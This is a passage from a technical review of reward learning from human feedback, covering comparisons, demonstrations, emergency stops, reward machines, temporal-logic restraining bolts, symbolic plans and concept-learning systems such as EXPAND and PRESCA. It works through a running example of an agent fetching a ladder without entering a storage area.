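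Under the regret model, unlimited comparisons of equal-length clips always identify the best policies, whether or not people make mistakes. The top-ranked clips have zero regret, and together they contain all of the best actions and no others.

However, regret-based answers reveal less about what the agent should do if its surroundings change. Suppose that walking past the storage area carries a 10% chance of slipping inside. One reward subtracts 2 for each slip, and another subtracts 0.2 for every walk past, whether or not the agent slips. Both subtract 0.2 per walk on average, so the $Q^*$ values and the regrets are identical. If a more slippery floor raises the chance to 50%, the first subtracts 1 on average and the second still subtracts 0.2. Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from $Q^*$ has this limitation. A person who judged by partial return would reveal the difference,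 because they would prefer a clip without a slip to one with a slip only under the first reward.

### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

People also show the agent what to do, correct it or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020 that a system should interpret all such feedback in the same way, as a reward-rational choice. The person has a set of options, each option corresponds to some behaviour, and the person is more likely to choose an option the more reward its behaviour earns. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write this as

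$$P(c \mid w) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, r_w(\psi(c))\big)$$

where $c$ is the option chosen, $\psi(c)$ is the behaviour it stands for, $w$ holds the weights of the reward, and $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the best option.

| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two clips | The chosen clip earns more |
| Demonstration | Every available action, at each step | The demonstrated action leads to the highest return |
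| Correction | The agent's trajectory and the person's improved version | The improved version earns more |
| Emergency stop | Halting the agent or letting it continue | Staying put from then on earns more than continuing |

If the ladder's owner stops the agent at the door of the storage area, they imply that standing at the door is better than what the agent was about to do, but they imply nothing about the planks. An owner who watches the agent go in and doesn't press stop has also made a choice, so this framework treats the absence of feedback as evidence, whereas TAMER ignores it. The system needs accurate information about which options the person had, because an owner who was out of the room did not choose to let the agent continue.

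Inverse reward design fits the same pattern, with possible reward functions as the options. For comparisons, the formula is the partial-return model, so the evidence for regret counts against that part of the framework. This objection applies less to demonstrations, because their formula uses $Q^*$, which accounts for future reward.

### How much each kind of feedback tells the agent

Larian and colleagues used this framework to compare the four kinds of feedback in the table. They assumed that the person never makes mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback then rules out some of the possible weights, and a smaller remaining set means less uncertainty about the reward.

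In a small grid world with two features and five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible reward weights most and emergency stops least. A single demonstration implies the chosen behaviour is at least as good as every alternative, while a single comparison, correction or stop rules out only one alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the range most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones or two with different starting points, whereas a demonstration only ranks the best behaviour above the rest.

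They also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to determine weights that matter in another, much as Alice's maps without lava could not show whether she minded lava. Their method therefore first selects environments that reveal different things about the reward, then selects the feedback to give in each. They tested it in two simulated worlds with 50 layouts each, 10 of which they held back. On the held-back layouts, rewards learned this way led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour and did better than rewards learned from the same amount of randomly chosen feedback.

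When the feedback was random, emergency stops worked better than comparisons in a world with lava. The stops came just before the agent entered the lava, while two random clips rarely differed in whether the agent touched it. A user with one specific objection may also do better with a stop button than with random pairs of clips. The method requires a teacher who already knows the true weights and every training layout, so the results show what ideal teaching could achieve.

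In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments with neural reward models in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. They compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons of descriptions. A description scores a whole group of similar states and actions. For example, a user might say that being anywhere in the storage area is bad. A program generated 10,000 items of each type from the true reward or from expert agents.

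The two kinds of description generally worked best, although demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. Descriptions were also the least affected when the researchers added errors, while ratings and comparisons were affected more. This is encouraging for users who would rather describe what they want than judge clips, but the simulated descriptions were unrealistically good because the program grouped the states automatically and gave each group its average true reward, which a person could not do.

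A learned reward closer to the true one did not reliably produce a better agent. A simulated humanoid trained from demonstrations performed almost as well as the experts, even though its learned reward correlated poorly with the true one. This can happen because very different rewards can have the same best policy, as the theory of reward shaping shows.

The researchers also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. For one running robot, the average worked as well as the best single type of feedback. For a walking robot, it worked no better than a typical single type and sometimes did worse, so collecting more kinds of feedback doesn't guarantee a better result.

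### Users who want different things

All of these methods assume that the answers come from one person, or from people who want the same thing. Suppose ten users compare the two ladder routes. Seven prefer the shorter route through the storage area, and three prefer the planks. A single reward model trained on their answers learns that people choose the storage route 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, so the agent takes the storage route every time.

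The agent therefore never does what the minority prefers, rather than doing so 30% of the time. The formula treats the three users' answers as occasional mistakes by one person with a mild preference for the storage route. It also gives the same result whether the three users slightly dislike the agent going in or cannot tolerate it.

One response is to learn how far to trust each person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend PEBBLE with a number $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$, which multiplies the reward difference between two trajectories:

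$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred by expert } k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward and the trust values together. An expert whose answers agree with the current reward gets a positive trust value, while the value for one who answers at random moves towards zero. If an expert is consistently wrong, the value becomes negative and the system learns from the opposite of each answer. The experts don't need to answer the same questions.

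The predictions stay the same if the reward and all the trust values change sign together, so the system could learn the exact opposite of the right behaviour. It avoids this only if most experts are reliable. In synthetic tests that met this condition, it learned the correct sign about 99% of the time. On four robot control tasks, it did better than PEBBLE and two methods that look for errors in individual comparisons.

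This works well if there is one correct reward and some of the experts are wrong. It could be worse than averaging when people sincerely disagree. If the three users who dislike the storage route consistently answer against the majority, the system may give them negative trust, reverse their answers, and count them as further evidence for the storage route.

Hosseini and colleagues contrast their approach with PrefMoE, a 2026 method by Yuan and colleagues for robots and other agents that learn from recorded behaviour. PrefMoE learns several reward models and combines them with weights that depend on the trajectory, rather than fitting one reward to all the answers.

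Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts the reward to each user. One network, the encoder, reads a small set of a user's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, $z$, that summarises what this user wants. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the same behaviour can score differently for different people. For a user with comparisons $D$, training maximises

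$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log P(D \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's answers. The second keeps the encoder's distribution $q$ close to a fixed starting distribution $p$, which limits how far a few answers can shift $q$. When a new user answers a few questions, the encoder estimates their $z$, and a policy trained with $z$ as an input adapts to them without further training.

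With enough data, the ten users' answers would fall into two groups with different values of $z$, and the three who prefer the planks would get an agent that uses them. But the system learns from past users which differences between people matter. If those users all either want the agent to avoid the storage area or don't mind if it goes in, the system has little basis for recognising a new user who wants the agent to go in and tidy up.

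## Stating preferences in a fixed symbolic vocabulary (2018 to 2022)

The ladder's owner can state their wish in four words, "avoid the storage area", so hundreds of comparisons are a roundabout way to convey it. From 2018 onwards, several groups let users write such wishes directly, as formulas over named facts such as "in the storage area" and "ladder delivered". Each fact is true or false at every step, and the user combines them with words like "and", "not" and "never". A program called the labelling function grounds the facts by examining each step and returning the set of facts that hold.

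"Never" needs more than a labelling function. It concerns the whole episode, so something has to remember whether the agent has already been inside.

### A reward machine for the ladder

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, supplied this memory with the reward machine, a small automaton that has a finite number of states and is in one of them at any time. Suppose the machine is in state $u$ and the agent's action $a$ takes it from $s$ to $s'$. The labelling function $L$ returns the facts $\sigma$ that hold for this step, and two rules then give the machine's next state and the agent's reward:

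$$\sigma = L(s,a,s'), \qquad u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma), \qquad r = \delta_r(u,\sigma)$$

The following machine expresses "deliver the ladder and never enter the storage area".

| Machine state | What happens | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | The agent delivers the ladder | 1 | End of episode |
| Clean | The agent is in the storage area | −1 | Entered |
| Clean | Anything else | 0 | Clean |
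| Entered | Anything | 0 | Entered |

Suppose each step also carries a penalty of 0.0045 and an episode lasts at most 100 steps, as before, but there is no bonus for the broken ladder. The planks route still earns 0.910. An agent that enters the storage area earns −1.45, because it loses 1 at the door and then takes the step penalty until the episode ends. Standing still earns −0.45. The agent therefore uses the planks if there are any and otherwise stays where it is.

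An owner who only meant "use the planks when there are planks" can change two rules, so that entering carries no penalty and a delivery in the state "Entered" gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. After step costs, an agent that has stayed out then earns at least 0.55 for a delivery, even if it takes all 100 steps. An agent that has gone in earns between 0.05 and 0.5, which is still better than standing still. With a penalty for each step inside the area, the owner had to count those steps to get this behaviour. Here they need to know only the step cost and the time limit, at least if the agent's moves always succeed.

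The first machine also counts "never" as permanently violated once the agent has gone in, so the agent loses nothing more by staying. An owner who wants it to leave has to add a penalty for each further step inside.

### Adding the machine's state to the agent's

When the agent is one step from the target and carrying a ladder, the image is the same whether or not the agent has been in the storage area. Under the first machine, however, the delivery earns 1 in one case and nothing in the other. An agent that sees only the image cannot learn to tell these cases apart, so the policy takes the pair $(s,u)$ as input, written $\pi(a \mid s,u)$. The next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action. The enlarged problem is therefore an ordinary MDP, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it.

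The same device handles a preference for visiting the garden before delivering the ladder, with one machine state for before the visit and another for after. A finite machine can also check that the agent enters the storage area no more than three times, but not that it visits the garden at least as often as the storage area, because that could require counting without limit.

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) also use the machine to speed up learning. After each real step, their algorithm works out what the reward and next machine state would have been if the machine had been in each of its other states, and learns from all of these results. Suppose the ladder agent enters the storage area early in an episode and later reaches the target with a ladder. The agent earns nothing, but the algorithm also records that the same step would have earned 1 in the state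 "Clean". The agent thus learns how to deliver the ladder even from episodes in which it can no longer earn the reward. With tabular Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy.

They tested it on preferences much like the ladder owner's. In a small grid of offices, the agent had to deliver coffee, deliver mail, do both, or patrol four points, always without stepping on a decoration. Over 60 runs, agents with the extra experience learned all four tasks optimally and much faster than agents that only saw the machine's state. In a harder test, a simulated cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. It averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training, whereas a standard algorithm without the extra experience was still no better than random after 30 million steps. The extra updates take computing time, so one of the office tasks took about 12 seconds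 to learn instead of 2.5.

### Temporal logic and restraining bolts

Drawing an automaton by hand is awkward for a complicated wish, so some systems let the user write a formula and build the automaton from it. The usual language is linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. Its symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point" and $\Box$ means "always", so the ladder owner's wish becomes

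$$\Diamond\,\text{delivered} \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\,\text{in storage area}$$

A standard procedure turns this formula into an automaton with three states: the agent has not delivered and has stayed out, it has delivered and stayed out, or it has gone in. The agent earns a reward when the formula holds. In the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length.

Maclin and Shavlik's if-then advice of the 1990s did not change the reward, so later training could override the advice. A temporal logic formula does change the reward, so training encourages the agent to satisfy the formula. The user still has to choose how much reward to attach to the formula.

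*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) applied such formulas to agents that someone else designed. The name comes from *Star Wars*, where owners fit droids with restraining bolts to limit what they do. The bolt has its own sensors and evaluates its formulas on facts that the agent may not have access to. It gives the agent only the current state of the automaton and extra reward.

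In one example, a robot at a party knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are, but cannot recognise anyone or remember what it has served. The bolt's rule is to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of training. In the video game Breakout, a single bolt taught two agents, one that could only move its paddle and one that could also shoot, to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

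De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy this way without ever seeing the bolt's facts. The proof assumes that, given the agent's own features and the automaton's state, those facts have no further influence on what happens next. The party met this condition because the guests sat in fixed, known places, so the robot could learn what to bring to each seat. If the guests swapped seats between episodes, the robot could not tell where a minor was sitting before serving them.

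The bolt's designer also needs to know roughly how large the agent's own rewards are, or the bolt may have as little effect as the ladder owner's first penalty. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore do not guarantee that a trained agent will obey the bolt. A guarantee would require modeling how the agent's actions affect the facts the bolt uses, then checking the policy separately.

### Plans as instructions

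A user can also state only the goal and leave the steps to a planner. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020), an engineer describes a few high-level actions by what each requires and what it changes. "Deliver coffee", for example, requires having coffee. The planner finds a set of actions that reaches the user's goal, and reinforcement learning trains a separate policy to carry out each one. The plan fixes the order of two actions only where it matters. A robot must get the coffee before delivering it, but it can learn from experience whether to fetch the coffee or the mail first.

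Illanes and colleagues tested this on a similar office grid. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and bumping into a wall or stepping on a forbidden cell carried a penalty of 10. The agents trained on four tasks in turn, for 5 million steps per task. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and ran each agent ten times from each of ten starting positions. The results for the last task were as follows.

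| Agent | Training steps on the last task | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| With a plan | 70,000 | About 10 steps longer than optimal |
| Same high-level actions, no plan | 1,800,000 | About the same, later 5 steps longer than optimal |
| Q-learning | 3,850,000 | Optimal |

The first two agents had already practised the high-level actions on the earlier tasks, but the Q-learning agent had not, so the fair test of the plan is to compare the first two. Between them, the plan cut training by a factor of about 25. The agent with the plan took a slightly longer route, because following a plan rules out some policies, possibly including the best one.

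The plan specified what to fetch, but the preference for avoiding certain cells was expressed through the penalty of 10, because goals in this system describe only the final state. Likewise, a plan to make the ladder from planks would stop the agent from fetching the broken ladder, but not from cutting through the storage area on its way to the planks.

The engineer's description must also match the environment. In a second test, based on Minecraft, an agent that carried wood past a tool bench automatically turned the wood into a plank, but the planner's model left this out. There, an agent with a flexible plan did no better than one without a plan. It improved when the system kept checking which part of the plan still applied, but it never learned a high-quality policy.

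### The case for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati and colleagues (2021) argue that every agent should let people communicate with it in symbols, and they count reward machines and restraining bolts as examples. They argue that people have explicit knowledge and wishes, expect explanations in the same form, and would face an "intolerably high" burden if they could exchange these only through images, videos and recorded movements. They suggest that a similar burden may have led humans to develop language, and point out that people coin words even for largely tacit skills, such as basketball moves.

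The symbolic interface is added on top of whatever representations the agent uses internally. Users can still give the agent clips or demonstrations when they can't put a preference into words, but the agent should also accept advice and explain its behavior in terms they already understand.

The first of three challenges in building such an interface is collecting the concepts. Users and developers can list them, and programs can extract them from documents about the domain. Kambhampati and colleagues propose shared databases of concepts, so that many systems and users can share the work.

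The second challenge is grounding. For everyday objects, existing image-recognition systems may be enough, since people mostly agree on what counts as a car or a ladder. Specialised terms need classifiers trained on positive and negative examples, preferably from the person who uses the term, so that the classifier captures what that person means by it. For example, owners might differ on whether the doorway is part of the storage area.

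The third challenge is to expand the vocabulary, because the initial list of concepts will almost always be incomplete. The agent has to detect that it lacks a concept and then learn it from the user, as Soni and colleagues' system does. An agent that has more knowledge than its users may also have to teach them new concepts to explain its actions.

### EXPAND: pointing at what matters

Kambhampati and colleagues' main example of taking advice is EXPAND, a system that several of them had helped to build. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* to address a weakness of "good" and "bad" buttons, which don't let trainers explain their judgments. In EXPAND, the trainer presses a button and also marks the objects that matter. An object detector outlines and tracks everything it recognises, so in a driving game the trainer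 only has to deselect the irrelevant cars and lanes.

The system then makes several copies of the image with everything except the marked objects blurred to different degrees. The agent uses a form of Q-learning and trains on its ordinary reward, but the feedback also adjusts its values directly. If the trainer called an action good, training closes the gap between its value and that of the best action. If a "bad" action currently has the highest value, training pushes it below the next best by a fixed margin. The system applies the same feedback to the blurred copies. It also penalises the network for valuing actions differently when only the irrelevant parts of the image have changed. With $f_i(s)$ for the $i$-th of $g$ blurred copies of state $s$, this penalty is

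$$L_I = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\big|\,Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\,\big|$$

An owner who pressed "bad" at the door of the storage area could mark the agent and the area but not the broken ladder. The blurred copies would then show the same mistake without a recognisable ladder, so the network would be less likely to associate the criticism with the ladder.

In tests with simulated trainers on Pong and a small taxi task, EXPAND needed about 35% less experience and feedback than agents that learned from the buttons alone. On one level of Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than one of those agents. When Guan and colleagues replaced the blurring with a penalty on the network for attending to different regions from the trainer's, the agent failed to learn any of the five tasks. Blurring the whole image did not help either.

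They also ran a small test with human trainers on the driving game Enduro, with three runs per method and at most 30 minutes of feedback in each. Trainers who also marked objects gave about a sixth fewer judgments than those who only pressed buttons (an average of 2,026 versus 2,405), but their agents learned to play better.

EXPAND uses symbols only while the trainer is giving feedback. Afterwards the agent has a network with adjusted weights, and nothing in it records that the storage area mattered. The experiments measured game scores, and although Guan and colleagues expect the method to work for personal preferences too, they did not test this.

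### How well the argument holds up

Kambhampati and colleagues claim that exchanging only clips is too great a burden, but they did not measure that burden. EXPAND's human test shows that adding labels to feedback takes little effort, not that using clips alone takes too much. At the speed of Christiano's raters, the 700 comparisons for one robot task took between 35 minutes and an hour, which is tedious but tolerable. The argument is stronger for a user with one explicit wish, who would spend that time conveying what fits in a short sentence and would have to start again for the next wish.

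*What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim about mental burden, but its study of 36 people examined how they changed what they meant by a word during a conversation. In one scenario, participants described a "good activity" for a friend's last day in San Francisco. A chatbot first linked "good" to "thrilling", and later mentioned that the friend loved baking. Participants often changed what they meant in response to such suggestions, especially when these included social context. A classifier trained on a user's examples of a "good" outing could therefore be out of date by the end of the conversation. This is much less likely with a term like "storage area", which refers to a physical place.

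Noise in the groundings is a more serious problem for reward machines. Suppose the classifier for the storage area has an independent 1% chance of firing wrongly on each step. Over the 20 steps of the planks route, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. A single false alarm moves the machine to "Entered" for the rest of the episode, and the agent then has no reason to deliver the ladder. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of perfect detectors is often unrealistic. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that learned groundings will always be noisy, and say that any method that uses them must either tolerate mistakes or check with the user.

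Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, showed how hard it is to tolerate classifier errors. One of their agents had to drive past a traffic light and treated its classifier's output as correct. It learned to run the red light in reverse, because its only camera faced forwards and could not see the light as the car backed towards it.

Keeping track of probabilities did not necessarily help. In another test, a robot had to dig up gold, and it believed with probability 0.3 that a certain square contained some. If it treats every dig there as an independent chance, its belief that it has found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and to $1-0.7^k$ after $k$ digs. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so the probability stays at 0.3 however many times the robot digs. The robot learned to dig in the same place repeatedly.

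Li and colleagues got much better results by training a network to estimate the machine's state from everything the agent had seen so far, so the network can learn that repeated errors are correlated. Agents with this network did about as well as those with perfect labels. But the network needs training episodes labelled with the true machine state, and each new machine needs its own network. The agents also received the true rewards during training, so someone or something must correctly judge whether the user's wish was met.

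In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) goes further by learning the reward machine from noisy labels while the agent trains. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents with handmade reward machines. This could spare users from designing the machines, but the system still needs a list of the facts that the labels refer to.

A preference that the vocabulary cannot express is harder to deal with than a noisy label, because the mistake may go unnoticed. Suppose the owner wants the ladder agent to stay out of the storage area, but the agent has no word for that area, only one for "carrying the broken ladder". If the only broken ladder on the map is in the storage area, "don't carry the broken ladder" could explain most of the times the owner pressed "bad". An agent that adopted this rule would use the planks, but would still cut through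 the storage area to reach them.

Kambhampati and colleagues foresaw this danger and proposed that the agent should always remain somewhat unsure of its interpretation. They also describe a system for explaining an agent's decisions that concludes its vocabulary is incomplete when it can't find an explanation. Neither safeguard is enough for the ladder agent, which has found an explanation that fits. Its uncertainty would help only if it included the possibility that the owner objects to something the agent has no word for.

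Reward machines, temporal formulas, restraining bolts and symbolic plans all assume that every concept the user needs is already in the vocabulary and has a grounding. Even Li's and Parac's systems, which allow the labels to be wrong, start from a fixed list of facts. If nobody has built a detector for the storage area, the owner can still write a formula that mentions it, but the agent cannot evaluate it.

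## Letting users add new concepts: PRESCA (2022 to 2023)

A developer could build the missing detector by hand, but the next user may need a different one, so Soni and colleagues let users teach the agent new concepts themselves. They published their system, PRESCA ("preference specification through concept acquisition"), in October 2022 and revised it in January 2023. It starts with a few concepts it can already recognise. If the user wants the agent to avoid a concept outside this set, PRESCA shows them pictures of states, and they mark whether the concept is present in each. PRESCA trains a classifier on these labels, then trains the agent with a penalty for every state in which the classifier detects the concept.

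The number of questions depends on which pictures the user sees. Suppose the ladder agent is in the storage area in 2% of the states it reaches by moving at random. The owner would have to look at about 5,000 random pictures to find 100 that show it there. PRESCA uses a hint from the owner about how the world works to find pictures that are more likely to show the agent in the storage area.

### What must come before the broken ladder

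The owner's hint is that the agent has to be in the storage area to get the broken ladder. If PRESCA can already recognise when the agent has that ladder, it lets the agent take random actions until "has broken ladder" changes from false to true. The agent must have been in the storage area just before the change, so that earlier state is a positive example without anyone having to label it. PRESCA collects 40 such examples, which Soni and colleagues call seeds, for the concept the user wants to avoid.

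The hint is part of a causal model, a graph whose arrows lead from each concept to the concepts it makes possible. An equation lists the possible causes of each concept, for example

$$\text{has ladder} = \text{has broken ladder} \lor \text{has planks}$$

where $\lor$ means "or". If the agent gains a ladder on the step from $s$ to $s'$, at least one of the concepts on the right was true in $s$.

With two possible causes, the state $s$ is only a likely example of having the broken ladder, because the agent may have used planks. PRESCA therefore asks the user to confirm the example. It also asks for confirmation if it detected the later concept with a classifier it had learned itself. It skips the question only when there is a single cause and the known concept has a reliable grounding. Without that check, a mistaken hint can lead PRESCA to accept wrong examples. If the owner has forgotten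 a second broken ladder beside the crafting station, PRESCA will accept pictures of the agent at the crafting station as examples of the storage area.

PRESCA can derive the hint if developers have already written a symbolic model of the task, such as the one Illanes's planner uses. Otherwise the user has to supply the hint. Either way, some known concept must depend on the new one. If a user wants the agent to keep off a flower bed, there may be no such concept, because standing in a flower bed isn't a step towards anything else.

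### Nearby pictures and random pictures

The seeds all show the agent about to pick up the broken ladder. A classifier trained on these alone might learn to recognise the ladder on the floor instead of the area around it. PRESCA gathers more varied examples by relying on two assumptions.

The locality assumption is that a concept that is true in one state will probably still be true a few actions later. PRESCA starts short random walks from the seeds and queries the user about the states along the way until it has 100 positive examples. The rarity assumption is that any one concept is true in only a small share of states, so PRESCA looks for negative examples by querying the user about random states until it has 200.

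Both assumptions hold for a storage area, but not for every concept. "Bumping into a wall" lasts a single step, so a walk from a seed would find mostly negatives. "The lights are on" might be true half the time, so PRESCA would need about 400 random pictures to find 200 negatives. This is less serious, because the same pictures would supply plenty of positives without any hint.

### When the next concept is unknown too

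PRESCA may also lack the concept of a broken ladder. If it starts with only "has ladder", it works backwards. It finds moments when the agent gains a working ladder, and the owner confirms whether the agent had the broken one just before. It then trains a classifier for "has broken ladder" on 20 confirmed examples. PRESCA uses this classifier to find when the agent picks up the broken ladder, and the states just before are candidates for the storage area. If PRESCA starts with only "ladder at the target", it has to learn two intermediate concepts before it can learn the storage area.

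An intermediate classifier can be fairly rough, since the user checks the candidates it produces. PRESCA generates most of the labels used to train it. In 15 of the examples, the user draws a box around the part of the image that shows the concept. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct small image patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and PRESCA compares these lists to measure how similar two patches are. It then searches a large set of unlabelled images for patches like the ones the user marked. For each box, the 5% of images with the closest match become positive examples. The 75% of images that match the boxes least well on average become negative examples.

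Some of these labels are wrong, so PRESCA keeps a running estimate $\varepsilon$ of how often the rough classifier's candidates are right. The estimate starts at 1 and, after each candidate, moves a tenth of the way towards the success rate so far. With probability $\varepsilon$, the next question is about another candidate. Otherwise, PRESCA asks about a nearby or random state to collect reliable labels for the intermediate concept. If half the candidates are wrong, $\varepsilon$ moves towards 0.5 and about half the questions serve each purpose. If PRESCA collects enough reliable labels before it has enough seeds, it trains a better classifier and uses that instead.

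The concept the user wants to avoid always gets the full set of labels, because the penalty depends on it directly.

### From the classifier to a penalty

Soni and colleagues' test uses the rewards from the first ladder example: 1 for the delivery, 2 for the broken ladder and −0.0045 per step. The penalty of 2 now applies to every state in which the classifier detects the storage area. If the storage route takes $n$ steps, $k$ of them inside the area, its return without discounting is

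$$1 + 2 - 0.0045\,n - 2k$$

If the agent spent only one step inside, the penalty would cancel the bonus for the broken ladder, and the shorter storage route would still be better. But the agent needs one step to enter and another to pick up the ladder, so $k$ is at least 2 and the planks route is better. If the penalty came from a potential, leaving would cancel it, but here the penalty remains.

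The result depends on the classifier detecting the area both times. The table shows what happens on the two routes from the first example if the classifier makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular picture.

| Classifier | Return, planks route | Return, storage route | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 0.910 | −1.072 | Planks route |
| Misses one of the two storage states | 0.910 | 0.928 | Storage route |
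| Misses both | 0.910 | 2.928 | Storage route |
| False alarm on one unavoidable state of the planks route | −1.090 | −1.072 | Standing still (−0.450 over 100 steps) |

A trained network always gives the same output for the same image. If it fails to recognise the storage area when the agent is holding the broken ladder, the agent will learn to carry the ladder through that area on every episode. A false alarm is often harmless, because the agent can walk around the square and the two extra steps lower its total reward by 0.009, but it matters when there is no other route.

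Random errors do less harm here than they did to the reward machine, where a single false alarm removed any reason to deliver the ladder. If the classifier had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each step, the planks route would lose 0.4 on average and still be the best choice.

Users of PRESCA don't choose the size of the penalty, so someone else has to. Soni and colleagues rely on the penalty being large enough that every optimal policy reaches the goal and avoids the area. They could safely choose −2 because they had set the bonus themselves. On a map without planks, no penalty would produce a policy that does both.

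PRESCA handles only preferences for avoiding something. Soni and colleagues explain how to extend it to preferences for visiting a place. The agent's state would record whether the agent has been there, as in a reward machine, and the agent would receive a reward for the first visit.

### Ten maps and a user who never errs

Soni and colleagues tested PRESCA on ten maps of a 7-by-7 grid with the objects in random positions. A program stood in for the user, answering every question correctly and drawing the smallest box around the agent each time. The classifiers worked from images, but the agent learned with tabular Q-learning. The chain length in the table is the number of causal links between the storage area and the nearest concept that PRESCA already knew.

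| System | Chain length | Labels | Boxes | Maps where the agent met the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESCA | 1 | 303 | 0 | All |
| PRESCA | 2 | 381 | 15 | All |
| PRESCA | 3 | 382 | 30 | All |
| PRESCA without boxes | 2 | 527 | 0 | All |
| PRESCA without boxes | 3 | 689 | 0 | All |
| Agent with the original reward | – | 0 | 0 | None |

Every agent delivered the ladder on every map. The last row shows that an agent without PRESCA reliably goes against the user's wish. With a chain of three links, drawing 30 boxes reduced the number of labels needed by 307.

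The figure of 303 is weaker evidence of how many labels the task requires, because most of it comes from quotas of 100 positive and 200 negative examples that the researchers set in advance. They did not report whether the classifier would have worked with half as many. They also did not test querying random states without a causal hint, so the experiment does not measure how much labeling the hint saves.

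The agent satisfied both the task and the user on every map, so it never had to choose between them. The researchers also evaluated each agent on the maps it had trained on. A household robot would enter rooms missing from its training pictures, where a classifier is more likely to make the mistakes listed in the table of errors.

PRESCA gathers its pictures while the agent acts at random. Even on familiar maps, a random agent rarely makes a ladder and carries it through the storage area, so the classifier may see few pictures of this. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem for agents that choose actions using only named concepts. The system uses part of its labelling budget, trains the agent, and then collects new states with the improved agent for the next round. It trains several classifiers and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. With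 five classifiers and a yes-or-no concept, the disagreement score is highest, at 0.4, when they split three to two. The agents performed well with at most 500 labels in three simple environments and at most 5,000 in two Atari games. The labels came from the games' own programs, so this study had no human labellers either.

### Is labelling less work than comparing clips?

Soni and colleagues object to comparisons because the user has to give feedback on the whole task. They did not test whether this makes comparisons more work than labelling. The objection applies to Christiano's system, which had no other source of reward. But PRESCA's agent receives the task's own reward, and a comparison-based agent could receive it too. The comparisons would then have to teach only an additional reward term for the storage area. The test does not show whether that would take more or fewer than 303 answers.

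By a rough estimate, PRESCA takes less of people's time. In a related project, an expert labelled 100 states in two minutes, so 303 labels would take about six. Christiano's raters spent at least half an hour on one robot task, but they were teaching an entire way of moving. Soni and colleagues point out that later users can reuse a concept, which spreads the effort of labelling. If the owner stops minding, a developer can remove the penalty and retrain the agent without new feedback.

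Two studies with human participants tested a narrower claim, that comparisons teach more when people also name what mattered. In Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, people compared two short drives by a simulated car and then said which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their choice. The system assumes they name feature $f$ with probability

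$$P(f) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Phi_f(A)-\Phi_f(B)|\big)$$

where $\theta_f$ is the feature's weight in the reward, $\Phi_f$ is its total over a drive, and $\beta$ expresses how reliable people are. Suppose the ladder owner compares two routes that differ by two steps in the storage area, with a weight of 2, and by four steps in length, with a weight of 0.0045. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that they name the storage area 98% of the time. The answer rules out most rewards in which length is what matters.

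Ten students answered 20 questions of each kind. In ten new traffic situations, they then chose between a car trained on comparisons alone and one trained on comparisons with reasons. They preferred the car trained with reasons 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people also answered the comparisons more reliably when they had to give a reason. This may be because the system chose pairs of drives that differed in only a few respects.

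In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used what people leave out of their answers. If the ladder owner prefers the planks clip "because of the storage area", they presumably don't mind what the agent was carrying. The system can then swap the planks and the broken ladder between the two clips and keep the owner's answer for the new pair. This turns one answer into several training examples, which together show that the broken ladder was not the problem.

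Peng and colleagues gave 36 people the rules for scoring imaginary mushrooms and asked them to compare pairs. Twelve people only compared the pairs, twelve also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and twelve did both and described the important features in words. The last group's answers led to the most accurate reward models, especially when only one or a few of the six features mattered. This group did not take significantly longer or report more frustration than the first group. The second group did take longer than the first.

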